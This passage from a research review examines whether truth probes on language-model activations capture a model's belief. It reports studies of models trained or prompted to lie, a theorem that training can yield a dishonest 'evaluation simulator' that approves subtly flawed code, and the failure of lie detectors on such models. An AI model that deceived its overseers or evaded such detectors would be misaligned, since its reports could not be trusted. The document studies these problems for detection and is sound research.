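where each set of statements, such as negated statements about cities, has its own mean $\mu$. The general direction $t_G$ tracks truth. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ tracks $\tau p$, which is whether the statement would be true without its "not". The truth vector is therefore $t_G + t_P$ for plain statements and $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, a probe along the vector for plain statements has this loading on negated ones:

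$$(t_G + t_P)^\top(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

When $t_P$ is longer, the loading is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Fitting on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions, much as mixed fitting separated truth from the prescribed answer. *Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional pattern in models from the Llama and Gemma families.

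The balance between the general and polarity-sensitive directions changes across the model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes' AUROC on negated statements was about 0, but probes from later layers transferred well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger et al., who studied layer 12 of a similar model, had measured the directions partway through the computation.

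*Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that whether a probe works in a new context also depends on the model. With Llama-2-7B, probes trained on plain statements failed on the negated versions in all six topics tested. They succeeded in four topics with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. The paper therefore disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attributes the failures to an inconsistency in the model rather than to the probes. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which requires only that the loading have the right sign.

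The model and the layer may both affect the results. The 8-billion-parameter model gave mixed results at about the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. But the choice of layer can't easily explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used the last layers of LLaMA 30B, and a later model would have done well at its last layers.

Replacing "larger" with "smaller" can have the same effect as adding "not". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. Accuracy was 7 percent with Llama-2-13B and 55 percent with Llama-2-70B. A classifier that saw only the wording, and had learned which numbers usually make "larger" true, scored 0 percent. The smaller model's probe was almost as wrong, while the larger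 model's probe did much better but was still close to guessing.

### Other topics, tasks and surroundings

Transfer is often good when statements differ mainly in subject matter or in the kind of truth involved. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth, including factual, logical and fictional truth, worked on the others. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to these types, and neither did probes trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, which had an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So this model has a common direction, although a probe trained on a single dataset may miss it.

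Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transferred less well as tasks required more steps. Truth became readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts but much later for arithmetic. Statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, behaved like arithmetic. Asking the model to assess correctness also changed the directions and could improve transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's own answers are right, and describes the directions for different tasks as orthogonal.

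The position of a lie in a conversation also affects how well a probe transfers. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that probes trained on single statements worked on short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. The probe reads the last token, which may carry little information about an earlier lie. Transfer improved greatly when the researchers ended every conversation with a phrase asking the model whether the conversation contained a lie. A phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving all the conversations the same ending. Psychologists standardise test instructions for a similar reason.

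Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the truth vector turns when the prompt includes a passage about the statement. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that leads to a false response from the one that leads to a true response. They did this with and without the passage, then calculated the angle between the two vectors. In all four models, the vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle was smallest around layer 15 but never reached zero.

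If a passage turns $v_g$ by 60 degrees without changing its length, the loading of a probe fitted without the passage is halved. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random or irrelevant text did.

These angles may make the truth vectors look more stable than they are. The researchers obtained each true and false response by telling the model to support or refute the statement, so the difference also contains a contrast between supporting and refuting, which is present with and without the passage. The method also can't test whether a fixed threshold would still work, because taking differences cancels out the baseline.

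### Changes to the model itself

A probe fitted to one version of a model can still work after developers train the model further. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction to Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models. It ranked 200 new true and false statements well, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. But it was not accurate enough for a strict filter, because the median true-positive rate was only 50 percent when false positives were held to 1 percent.

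In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred better between sycophantic lies and the five types of truth in base models than in the chat models built from them. Chat training apparently moved the models' representation of sycophantic lies further from their representations of other kinds of falsehood.

Models trained to lie are a harder test. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 models induced to lie by prompts, and all four worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection of the 13 models favoured beliefs that showed in that reasoning. Results on plain statements, such as those in *Social Priors*, therefore don't guarantee that a probe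 will detect lies after the model is trained further.

### How much invariance a comparison needs

Psychometricians disagree about which level of invariance researchers should demand. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats scalar invariance, or its counterpart for ratings on a scale, as the minimum for comparing the scores of people and language models, so equal loadings alone would not be enough. Lin adds that researchers may need to establish invariance before comparing models, versions of a model or sets of prompts.

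According to Sočan, most of the field regards scalar invariance as sufficient in practice, whereas Meredith thought that comparing individuals required strict invariance. Sočan shows that neither is enough for judging two people with the same total score. In the linear model, the best estimate of a person's factor value from a total score $S$ is

$$\omega_g\,\frac{S - \sum_j\tau_j}{\sum_j\lambda_j} \;+\; (1-\omega_g)\,\kappa_g$$

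where $\kappa_g$ is the group's average factor value and $\omega_g$ is the share of the total score's variance that the factor explains. Suppose that $\omega_g$ is 0.8 in both groups, the group averages are 0 and −1, and two people have a score that would mean a factor value of 1 if it contained no error. The best estimates are 0.8 for the person from the first group and 0.6 for the other. The test itself works in exactly the same way for both.

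Equal scores support equal estimates only if the groups also have equal averages and equal values of $\omega_g$. The estimates differ little when $\omega_g$ is high and similar across groups. At 0.95, for example, the estimates would be 0.95 and 0.90.

Likewise, a probe score slightly above the threshold is weaker evidence of belief in a context where the model disbelieves almost every text, even if the probe works perfectly well there. Scalar invariance is therefore not enough for judging single texts. Other uses require less than scalar invariance. Ranking texts within one prompt requires only a positive loading, and comparing the gap between true and false texts under two prompts requires equal loadings but not equal baselines.

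### Anchors and invariant rivals

Researchers can't test invariance from scores alone. For any number $c$,

$$\tau_j + \lambda_j\,\xi = (\tau_j - c\lambda_j) + \lambda_j(\xi + c)$$

so a change in everyone's ability can always pass for a change in the intercepts. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs an anchor, an item assumed to work in the same way in both groups.

In the vocabulary example, the item means are 5, 5 and 5 at school A and 5, 5 and 3 at school B. With the first item as the anchor, the schools have equal ability and the third item is too hard for B's pupils. With the third item as the anchor, B's pupils are two units less able and the other two items are too easy for them. Both accounts fit the means perfectly. Most people would choose the first account because two items agree on it, but those two might share a bias.

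A probe needs anchors for the same reason. If a persona lowers all the scores by the same amount, the model may have come to doubt everything a little, or the baseline may have moved. An anchor would be a statement that the model believes equally firmly with and without the persona, perhaps that cats are mammals. The researcher has to know that the model's belief stayed the same, not just that the statement is true. With an unusual persona, the researcher may be trying to find out whether such a belief survives.

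Even with good anchors, invariance shows only that a score means the same thing across contexts, and a feature other than belief can also meet that test. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could be mistaken for truth on ordinary test statements, such as being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by the scientific community. A model might represent scientific consensus along the same direction, with the same baseline, in every prompt and on every topic, but represent its own belief along different directions in different contexts. A search for the most invariant direction would then find scientific consensus rather than the model's belief.

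## What further information would single out the model's belief?

To rule out rivals such as scientific consensus, researchers need information that distinguishes them from the model's belief. The easiest kind to obtain is a few known answers.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose a search has narrowed the choice to $K$ classifiers, one of which is the model's belief. Each labelled question eliminates the classifiers that get it wrong. If the remaining classifiers always split evenly, $n$ labels leave $K/2^n$ of them, so about $\log_2 K$ labels are enough, or ten for $K = 1{,}000$. The researcher can find suitable questions without knowing any answers, by running the classifiers on a large pool of questions and picking one on which about half of those remaining say yes. Only the questions picked need labels. Roger estimates that choosing among CCS's directions takes at least 20 bits, which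 corresponds to at least about a million classifiers and 20 labels.

Random questions are less efficient. If every rival disagrees with the model's belief on a share $d$ of questions, a given rival survives $n$ labels with probability $(1-d)^n$. The probability that any rival survives is then at most

$$(K-1)(1-d)^n$$

The table shows how many labels push this below 1 percent when $K$ is 1,000.

| Share of questions on which each rival differs from belief | Labels needed |
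|---|---|
| 50 percent | 17 |
| 10 percent | 110 |
| 1 percent | 1,146 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

These figures assume that the belief probe answers every labelled question correctly. If it is right only 90 percent of the time, it has a 35 percent chance of matching all ten labels, so in practice a researcher would use more labels and keep the candidates with the fewest errors. Mistaken beliefs are a bigger problem, because when the model believes a common misconception, the correct label counts against the belief probe and in favour of a better-informed rival. Good questions to label are therefore those whose answers the model almost certainly knows.

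The last row of the table matters most for developers' intended use. One rival feature is what a careful human would conclude. Reliable labels record what careful humans concluded, so this feature agrees with the truth on every labelled question. The two differ on cases such as a program with a flaw too subtle for any reviewer to notice, but nobody has labels for such cases. Combining easy labels with the CCS loss on hard questions, as Canavan and colleagues did, doesn't separate the two features either, because both satisfy the consistency constraints.

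### Training on answers alone

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state this difficulty as a theorem about training. They want a model that honestly answers questions about things its developers can't observe, and they define an honest answer as the one the model itself considers most probable. They describe the training setup as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows between facts, observations, decisions and rewards show what can affect what.

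In their example, a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer rewards its answers. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss subtle flaws in other code. Two goals then lead to the same behaviour throughout training:

- say whether the code is correct
- say what the engineer would conclude

An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere gets full reward in training, and later approves the flawed code because the engineer would. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. They prove that a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. The result is stronger if the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, because every optimal agent must then copy them.

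The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Feedback depends only on the agent's answers and on what the developers can observe.
- The evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- The developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- For all the developers know, training may produce any of the optimal agents.

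The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Given that assumption, a single badly behaved optimal agent is enough to prove the result. In practice, training might favour honest agents, perhaps because answering from one's own view is simpler than also modelling an engineer. The theorem shows only that developers can't be certain of avoiding a dishonest agent, and it doesn't estimate how likely one is.

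The theorem doesn't directly cover methods that read activations. Two agents can give identical answers throughout training but compute them differently, and their activations may show the difference. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on such methods to future work. A probe also doesn't require an honest model, since a dishonest one may still represent the truth. But a dishonest model may also represent the evaluator's verdict along a separate direction, and the two directions classify every labelled example the same way. The researcher then needs a reason other than the labels to prefer one direction.

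### Listing the truth-like features

Listing a model's truth-like features, as Burns proposed in 2022, might help single out its belief. Representing whether a statement is true, and whether a human would call it true, helps a model predict text. Representing what Bill Gates would think of the statement is of little use unless the prompt mentions him. So only a few truth-like features may be present consistently. A researcher could find one with a method like CCS, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until none were left. Burns expected that one to three bits of further information would then pick out the model's belief, and thought that needing even ten would not be much worse.

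Burns also proposed a way to get one of those bits without labels. On a question that no human can answer, the probability given by a feature for human opinion should be near 50 percent, while that given by a feature for a very capable model's belief should be close to 0 or 100 percent.

This test fails when people are confident and wrong, as when reviewers miss a flaw in code and are sure the code is correct. The search can also fail. If human opinion and the model's belief agree on 95 percent of a balanced set of questions, their correlation is about 0.9, so a search that finds human opinion first and then requires the next feature to be uncorrelated with it can't return the belief.

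Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. They expect a very capable model to represent other agents as capable as itself. It might even represent an agent that shares all its views except on the statement in question, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if one were wrong. Some of these features may appear only under particular prompts, so the list would depend on which prompts the researcher tried. They think it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from its knowledge of others, but they could not think of a way to search for that difference.

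The number of features matters less than this disagreement suggests, because the number of labels needed grows slowly with it. A million features need only ten more labels than a thousand do. It matters much more whether each rival disagrees with the belief on some question that people can check. The almost identical agent in the previous paragraph may never disagree on such a question.

### Models trained to give one character wrong answers

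In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether probes can find the truth when a model has learned to say something else. They fine-tuned eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

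The hardest test was to train a probe only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and apply it to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The researchers measured how much of the truth a probe recovered by

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained to give correct answers in Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

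| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (labels) | 75 | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs (labels) | 72 | – |
| Logistic regression on single prompts (labels) | 68 | – |
| CCS | 54 | 15 |
| Top component of pair differences | 54 | 36 |

When questions of all difficulties were included, the best probe recovered 89 percent.

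This success depended on the choice of layer. The training data can't explain it, because the truth and the model's answer coincide in Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on the training context as at its best layer. The layer they chose was usually in the middle of the model. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Choosing an early layer needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but it assumes that the model computes the truth before it computes its answer.

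CCS and the top component got worse when Bob's prompts were added to the fitting data, even though the researchers used correct answers to set the sign. Mixed contexts had the opposite effect in Jayabahu's game, where labels determined which feature the probe followed. Without labels, the extra prompts probably just add another feature that the method could pick up, namely what the character in the prompt would say. Ending every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct helped somewhat. With Mistral 7B, it raised the recovered share from 23 to 39 percent for CCS and from 35 to 67 percent for the top component.

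In the reverse experiment, probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts tended to keep predicting Bob's answers in Alice's prompts. So the models represented Bob's view even when Bob wasn't there, and it persisted in the same way as the truth. This supports the reply to Burns, at least for models with specially trained characters. It also means that the successful probes could have recovered Alice's view. Fine-tuning had taught the models that Alice's answers are correct, so the experiment doesn't distinguish her view from the model's own. Mallen and colleagues consider it implausible that, in most contexts, a model keeps a separate record of what, say, Jennifer Aniston knows.

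A detector trained on the probe outputs from all layers, using only Alice's easy questions, flagged Bob's hard questions as unusual with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector can warn a researcher that the model is working differently, but it doesn't show what the model believes.

### Data from several environments

Labels give information about single questions. A researcher can also use how the data change between situations. Nonlinear independent component analysis avoids the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues by using an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of each observation. This variable changes how the factors are distributed but not how they produce the data.

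The earlier example with truth and Alice's opinion shows why this helps. The pair differences were $d_i = t_i u + a_i v$. In a first set of questions, half the answers are yes, and Alice says yes half the time, independently of the truth. The covariances of the differences are then

$$\Sigma_1 = uu^\top + vv^\top$$

which don't reveal $u$ or $v$ separately. In a second set, nine answers in ten are yes, and Alice still says yes half the time. The variance of $t$ is now 0.36, so

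$$\Sigma_2 = 0.36\,uu^\top + vv^\top, \qquad \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = 0.64\,uu^\top$$

The difference depends only on the truth vector $u$ and determines it up to its sign. A researcher doesn't need to know any individual answer, only that the balance of true answers changed and the balance of Alice's answers didn't. This is easy to arrange. For instance, pairing cities with countries at random produces statements that are nearly all false, and nobody has to check them.

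Even if the researcher doesn't know what changed, the two covariance tables determine the pair of vectors $u$ and $v$, as long as the two variances changed by different factors. If both had shrunk to 0.36, the second table would be a scaled copy of the first and would add no information.

*Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (2026) gives a nonlinear version of the result for environments that hold each concept near a preferred value, with varying tightness. In this setting, $r + 2$ environments are enough to recover $r$ concepts up to their order, scale and zero point. The environments must change the tightness in linearly independent ways, and the preferred values must also vary in ways that the tightness doesn't explain. In one demonstration, four environments identify two concepts.

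Features may also influence one another, as truth influences Alice's opinion if she is usually right. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies this case when the observations are a linear mixture of the hidden factors. The paper is part of causal representation learning, the study of how to recover hidden variables and the causal relations between them. The paper's environments come from interventions on the factors, and the researcher need not know which factors each intervention affects. Choosing what Alice says in the prompt by coin flip would be one such intervention, because her opinion would no longer depend on the truth.

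With language models, researchers can go further and edit one part of the text at a time. Changing "Alice thinks it is positive" to "Alice thinks it is negative" reverses whether an answer agrees with her but does not change the review's sentiment. A truth score should therefore stay the same, and researchers can check this without knowing the sentiment. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) presents a method that uses differences between texts in which several concepts change at once. As with the professor's remark, though, changing Alice's stated opinion may change what the model believes, and the test would then reject the right feature.

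### What a language model would have to satisfy

These results apply to a language model only if it meets their conditions, some of which are doubtful.

The vectors $u$ and $v$ must be the same in every environment, a requirement the previous section called metric invariance. Adarsh and colleagues found that adding a passage to the prompt rotates the truth vector. If $u$ differs between the two sets of questions, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other no longer isolates it.

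There must also be enough environments. If the 131,000 features of the autoencoder that Paulo and Belrose trained were all separate concepts, the $r + 2$ rule would require 131,002 environments. Taking differences within pairs greatly reduces this number by cancelling everything the two halves share. New prompts are easy to write, but making them differ in linearly independent ways gets harder as the number of concepts grows. Adding tasks may not be enough either. For linear tasks, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves that data from enough tasks determine the subspace in which the concepts lie, but not the axes within it. In the example, such data would determine the plane of $u$ and $v$, but not which directions in it are $u$ and $v$.

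Some theory supports the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text, and derives that a model trained to predict the next token encodes a two-valued concept along a direction that a linear probe can read. An author's opinion is at least as natural an example of such a concept as truth, so the result also supports rival directions, such as one for opinion.

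The most important condition for identifying belief is that no rival feature changes along with it in every environment. The random pairs of cities and countries make most statements false, but an informed human would also reject most of them. The two features lose variance together, and the method finds a mixture of them. Separating them requires an environment that changes the truth but not what people would conclude, such as a set of programs into which someone has secretly inserted flaws that reviewers miss. Whoever inserts the flaws knows where they are and can supply labels that the reviewers don't have. This may be the most practical way past the limit on ordinary labels, although it covers only flaws that somebody knows how to make.

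Even after a method recovers the variables, someone must still identify which human concept each one represents. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) starts from variables recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Matching them to concepts then requires finding the right order and fitting a regression for each concept. This takes labelled examples, but fewer than learning the concepts from scratch.

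### Changing activations along a direction

So far, every test compares a probe's scores with something else. Researchers can also intervene on the model, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation and watching what the model does:

$$\phi \;\to\; \phi + \alpha\,\theta$$

If the output changes, later parts of the model respond to something along $\theta$. A probe's accuracy can't provide this evidence of use, because a probe can also read information that the model computes but doesn't use.

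Some directions pass this test. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) pushed activations along a direction for refusing to answer. In one group of 30 questions, the model began with a refusal 10 percent of the time without a push, 100 percent with the strongest push, and never with a strong push in the opposite direction. Pushing along a direction for correctness changed only a few answers, and those changed whichever way the researchers pushed. The paper's explanation is that a model can always produce a refusal, but a correct answer requires a specific fact, which no single direction can supply.

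Truth directions have given mostly weak results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested several on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, measuring the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average. The general direction, which works as a probe on every kind of truth, lowered it by about 7 percent. The paper suggests that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

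*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B gave a false answer although the true one was present internally. Removing the direction of a truth probe with 77 percent accuracy never restored the true answer, while removing the direction associated with the false word restored it in 11 cases.

In Jayabahu's game, the better truth probe had less influence on the answers. That probe was fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals, while the other was fitted to allies alone and confuses truth with the prescribed answer. Jayabahu tested both on a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to rivals on instruction. When the secret number was 1, pushing along the better probe's direction moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals only between 37 and 52 percent, while pushing along the other direction moved it between 16 and 93 percent. In a Gemma model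 trained through rewards to lie, the better probe's direction made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful.

A feature may still be the model's belief even if pushing on it doesn't change the output as expected, because the model may keep another copy of the information or may have already used the feature at an earlier layer or token. A successful push needs controls, because any large change to an activation can disturb the output. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) pushes in both directions and measures the effect on correct words and on random ones. If the log-probability of the correct word is 0.5 higher after a positive push than after a negative one, and the same difference for random words is 0.2, then only 0.3 of the effect is specific to the correct word.

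### Rivals that also affect the output

Even with such controls, an effect on the output doesn't single out belief. A feature for what the model is about to say should affect its answer more directly than belief does, so ranking candidates by their influence on answers would tend to select the wrong one when the model lies. Features also overlap. A push along a direction 20 degrees from $u$ towards $v$ moves the activation along $v$ by about a third of the push, so Alice's opinion might cause the whole effect.

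The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. If a model tells allies the secret number and tells rivals the opposite, the two features make different predictions.

| Push | Answer to an ally | Answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| towards believing that the number is 1 | more often 1 | more often 0 |
| towards giving the answer 1 | more often 1 | more often 1 |

One of Jayabahu's results fits the second row better. In a Qwen2.5-14B model trained to lie to rivals, a strong positive push along the direction fitted to both kinds of conversation made 57 percent of the answers truthful when the number was 1. If positive means towards 1, as the fitting labels suggest, a push on belief should have made the model lie and say 0. But the push was more than twice as long as a typical activation, so it may have disrupted the model in other ways. Jayabahu also warns that giving every trial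 the same push can't distinguish a bias towards one answer from the use of a truth feature.

This comparison separates the model's belief from its planned answer, but not from its estimate of what a careful human would conclude. If the model answers as an expert would, its reply will change when researchers push either feature. To tell belief from that estimate, researchers need a task in which only the facts matter, for example repairing a program that will be tested automatically and that no person will read. If a push towards "this function is flawed" makes the model rewrite the function, the direction affects more than what the model tells reviewers. A feature for the reviewers' verdict should matter less here than when the model writes a report for them, although the model might rely on its estimate of expert opinion in both tasks. Whether a feature must guide action in this way to count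 as a belief depends partly on what "belief" means.

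## Is there one fact about what a model believes?

Suppose two features of a model have passed every test so far. One of them may be the model's belief, although the evidence doesn't show which. We would then lack a piece of information, like someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. Or perhaps nothing about the model makes either feature the belief. The question would then be like asking which of South Africa's three capitals is the real one. Someone who asks that may already know everything relevant, because Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein each house a different branch of government and nothing further makes one of them "the" capital. In that case, further experiments on the model would only teach us more about two features we have already found.

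Psychometricians have argued for decades about which kind of question they are asking when they ask about a common factor.

### One unknown factor or many

Ben, one of the imaginary people who took the four-item test earlier, had an estimated ability of 0.20. One variable that gave him 0.65 and another that gave him −0.25 both met all the requirements of the factor model, so Guttman regarded both as common factors. On this view, which the psychometrician Peter Schönemann shared, Ben has no particular value on "the" factor, because the model doesn't single out one variable as the factor.

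McDonald objected that factors are "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On this view, Ben has one true factor value, but we can infer from the test only that it is probably near 0.20, with a typical error of about 0.5.

Maraun (1996) sided with Guttman in *Metaphor Taken as Math*, arguing that the dispute is about what justifies calling a variable a common factor of a set of tests. On this view, the model's equations are the only criterion, and infinitely many variables meet it. The idea of a single hidden factor comes from metaphors and other senses of the word "factor", not from the model.

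Mathematics can't settle this, because both sides accept the same formulas. Maraun seems right when the equations are all anyone has said about the factor. But if a psychologist has a particular quantity in mind, such as how fast nerves conduct signals, the equations are a hypothesis about that quantity, and Ben has one value for it whether or not anyone can measure it.

For a language model, the strongest version of Guttman's position starts with a list of everything a belief must do, such as stay consistent and work in new contexts. If several features do everything on the list, they have an equal claim to be called the belief, and there is no further fact about which one it is. The objection that one of them only represents what experts think relies on a condition missing from the list, so the objector should state that condition and test the features against it.

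This position is easier to accept for a model than for Ben. The two candidates for his ability differ only in dice rolls that the test never recorded. Two features of a model are functions of recorded numbers, and researchers can find out as much as they like about each. If they still can't say which one is the belief, they lack a rule for using the word "belief".

### A factor defined by its domain

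McDonald later argued that a factor's domain of possible items makes it unique. The argument depends on whether a factor is a cause that nobody has measured yet or a property the items share. To find out which one researchers have in mind, McDonald asks what grounds they would have for adding another item.

Suppose a tranquillizer reduces both muscle tension and scores on an anxiety test. If anxiety were muscle tension, "I need a massage" would be a good new test item. But people with paralysed limbs can report severe anxiety, so perhaps the drug acts on some process in the cortex instead. Nobody can report on the state of their cortex, so this theory doesn't help psychologists write new items. They still write them, because they can recognise another item of the same kind. McDonald concludes that psychologists treat the factor as a common property, whatever they say about causes. On this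 view, the factor is the limit of an endless series of observations that anyone could begin, rather than something hidden.

On this account, rival factors belong to rival domains. One researcher might extend the anxiety test with items such as "I feel anxious when I am alone", and another with "I feel anxious when I am in a crowd". Extraverts will tend to agree with the first and introverts with the second, so the two long tests could rank people differently. McDonald answers that analysing the individual items would reveal extraversion as a second factor. However, McDonald could not see how to write items that would make two extensions differ as much as Guttman's formula allows, and challenged other researchers to do so. McDonald also concedes that some attributes have no large domain. For example, a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine items.

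On this view, a model's belief is whatever its responses have in common across a specified range of questions and uses, which might include quizzes, bets, advice and corrections to an essay. Researchers can sample this range far more thoroughly than psychologists can, since a model doesn't get tired or remember the previous prompt. As in the anxiety example, if one research group adds prompts in which the user hopes a claim is true, and another adds prompts in which the user hopes it is false, each will measure belief mixed with flattery. Analysing all the prompts together should separate belief from flattery.

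Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out something close to this on a small scale. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For every case, they put 16 separate prompts to the model. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then assumed that each case has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the probability of deciding yes on prompt $j$ follows

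$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{1-\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

So a higher $z$ always makes yes more likely, by an amount that depends on the prompt. They also assumed that the 16 responses are independent given $z$, as test items must be in the factor model.

For the most capable models, the estimate of $z$ from one type of prompt correctly ordered two cases on the other type about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability alone gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the prompts together. Some weaker models required a higher probability when an offer was worded as a bet than when the same offer was worded differently, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest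 model.

In these tasks, a single number summarises what a capable model treats as likely. But the tasks are narrow, each with one yes-or-no unknown and one decision. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the number is a belief.

A more serious problem with defining belief by a domain is that, although specifying a domain does produce a single answer, the researcher chooses whose belief it is by choosing the domain. All 16 prompts addressed the model in its ordinary role. Someone could repeat the study while the model plays Charles Darwin in 1882, and might well find one number that predicts Darwin's answers. That domain would define Darwin's belief just as uniquely.

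### Keeping the score and dropping the belief

Schönemann and Steiger drew a different lesson from indeterminacy, proposing that researchers use components instead of factors. Peeters (2026), however, concludes in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that the factor model suits very-high-dimensional data because of properties that emerge at scale.

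Applied to a model, the same proposal would be to stop asking about belief and report the probe's score. Researchers would publish the probe's weights and judge the probe by what it predicts, such as factual errors or lies. A developer who wants to detect false statements may not care whether the probe measures a belief.

Johnson explains what researchers give up when they choose components. The estimate $\hat f$ predicts the test items as well as any factor does, because the undetermined part $u$ is unrelated to them. One could conclude that $u$ is a fiction. The philosopher John Norton argues this way about physical theories that agree on every observation and differ only in extra structure, such as which state of motion counts as absolute rest.

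Johnson replies that $u$ helps to explain correlations between the items that $\hat f$ alone leaves unexplained. A common factor explains them, in line with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation should have a common cause. The scores are less probable given $f$ than given $\hat f$, so Johnson regards factor analysis as a clear case of scientists giving up some predictive power for an explanation. Anyone who drops $u$ must reject a part of the factor model that may be true.

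Borsboom (2006) makes a related point about the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits that includes extraversion. If a trait is a principal component, it is a sum of test scores, and a sum can't cause the scores that went into it.

The case that a probe's score measures a cause is slightly stronger than the case for a personality component. Like the component, the score is a sum, and it doesn't explain why the entries of an activation vary together. But the model's output comes after the activation, and the activation's position along the probe's direction can affect what the model writes. The score may therefore measure a cause of the output, even though it can't be a cause of the entries. Someone who claims only that the score predicts well has no reason to expect this, and so has one less reason to trust the score in new conditions.

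### Four criteria for a belief representation

Whether there is one fact about what a model believes may depend on what we require of a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for counting a feature inside a model as a representation of belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the feature is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Someone learning an unknown language makes a similar assumption, that its speakers are usually right about whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy.
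- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, covers compound statements, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the feature works on every subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on the feature in producing its output. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might start recommending a newspaper for the rain.

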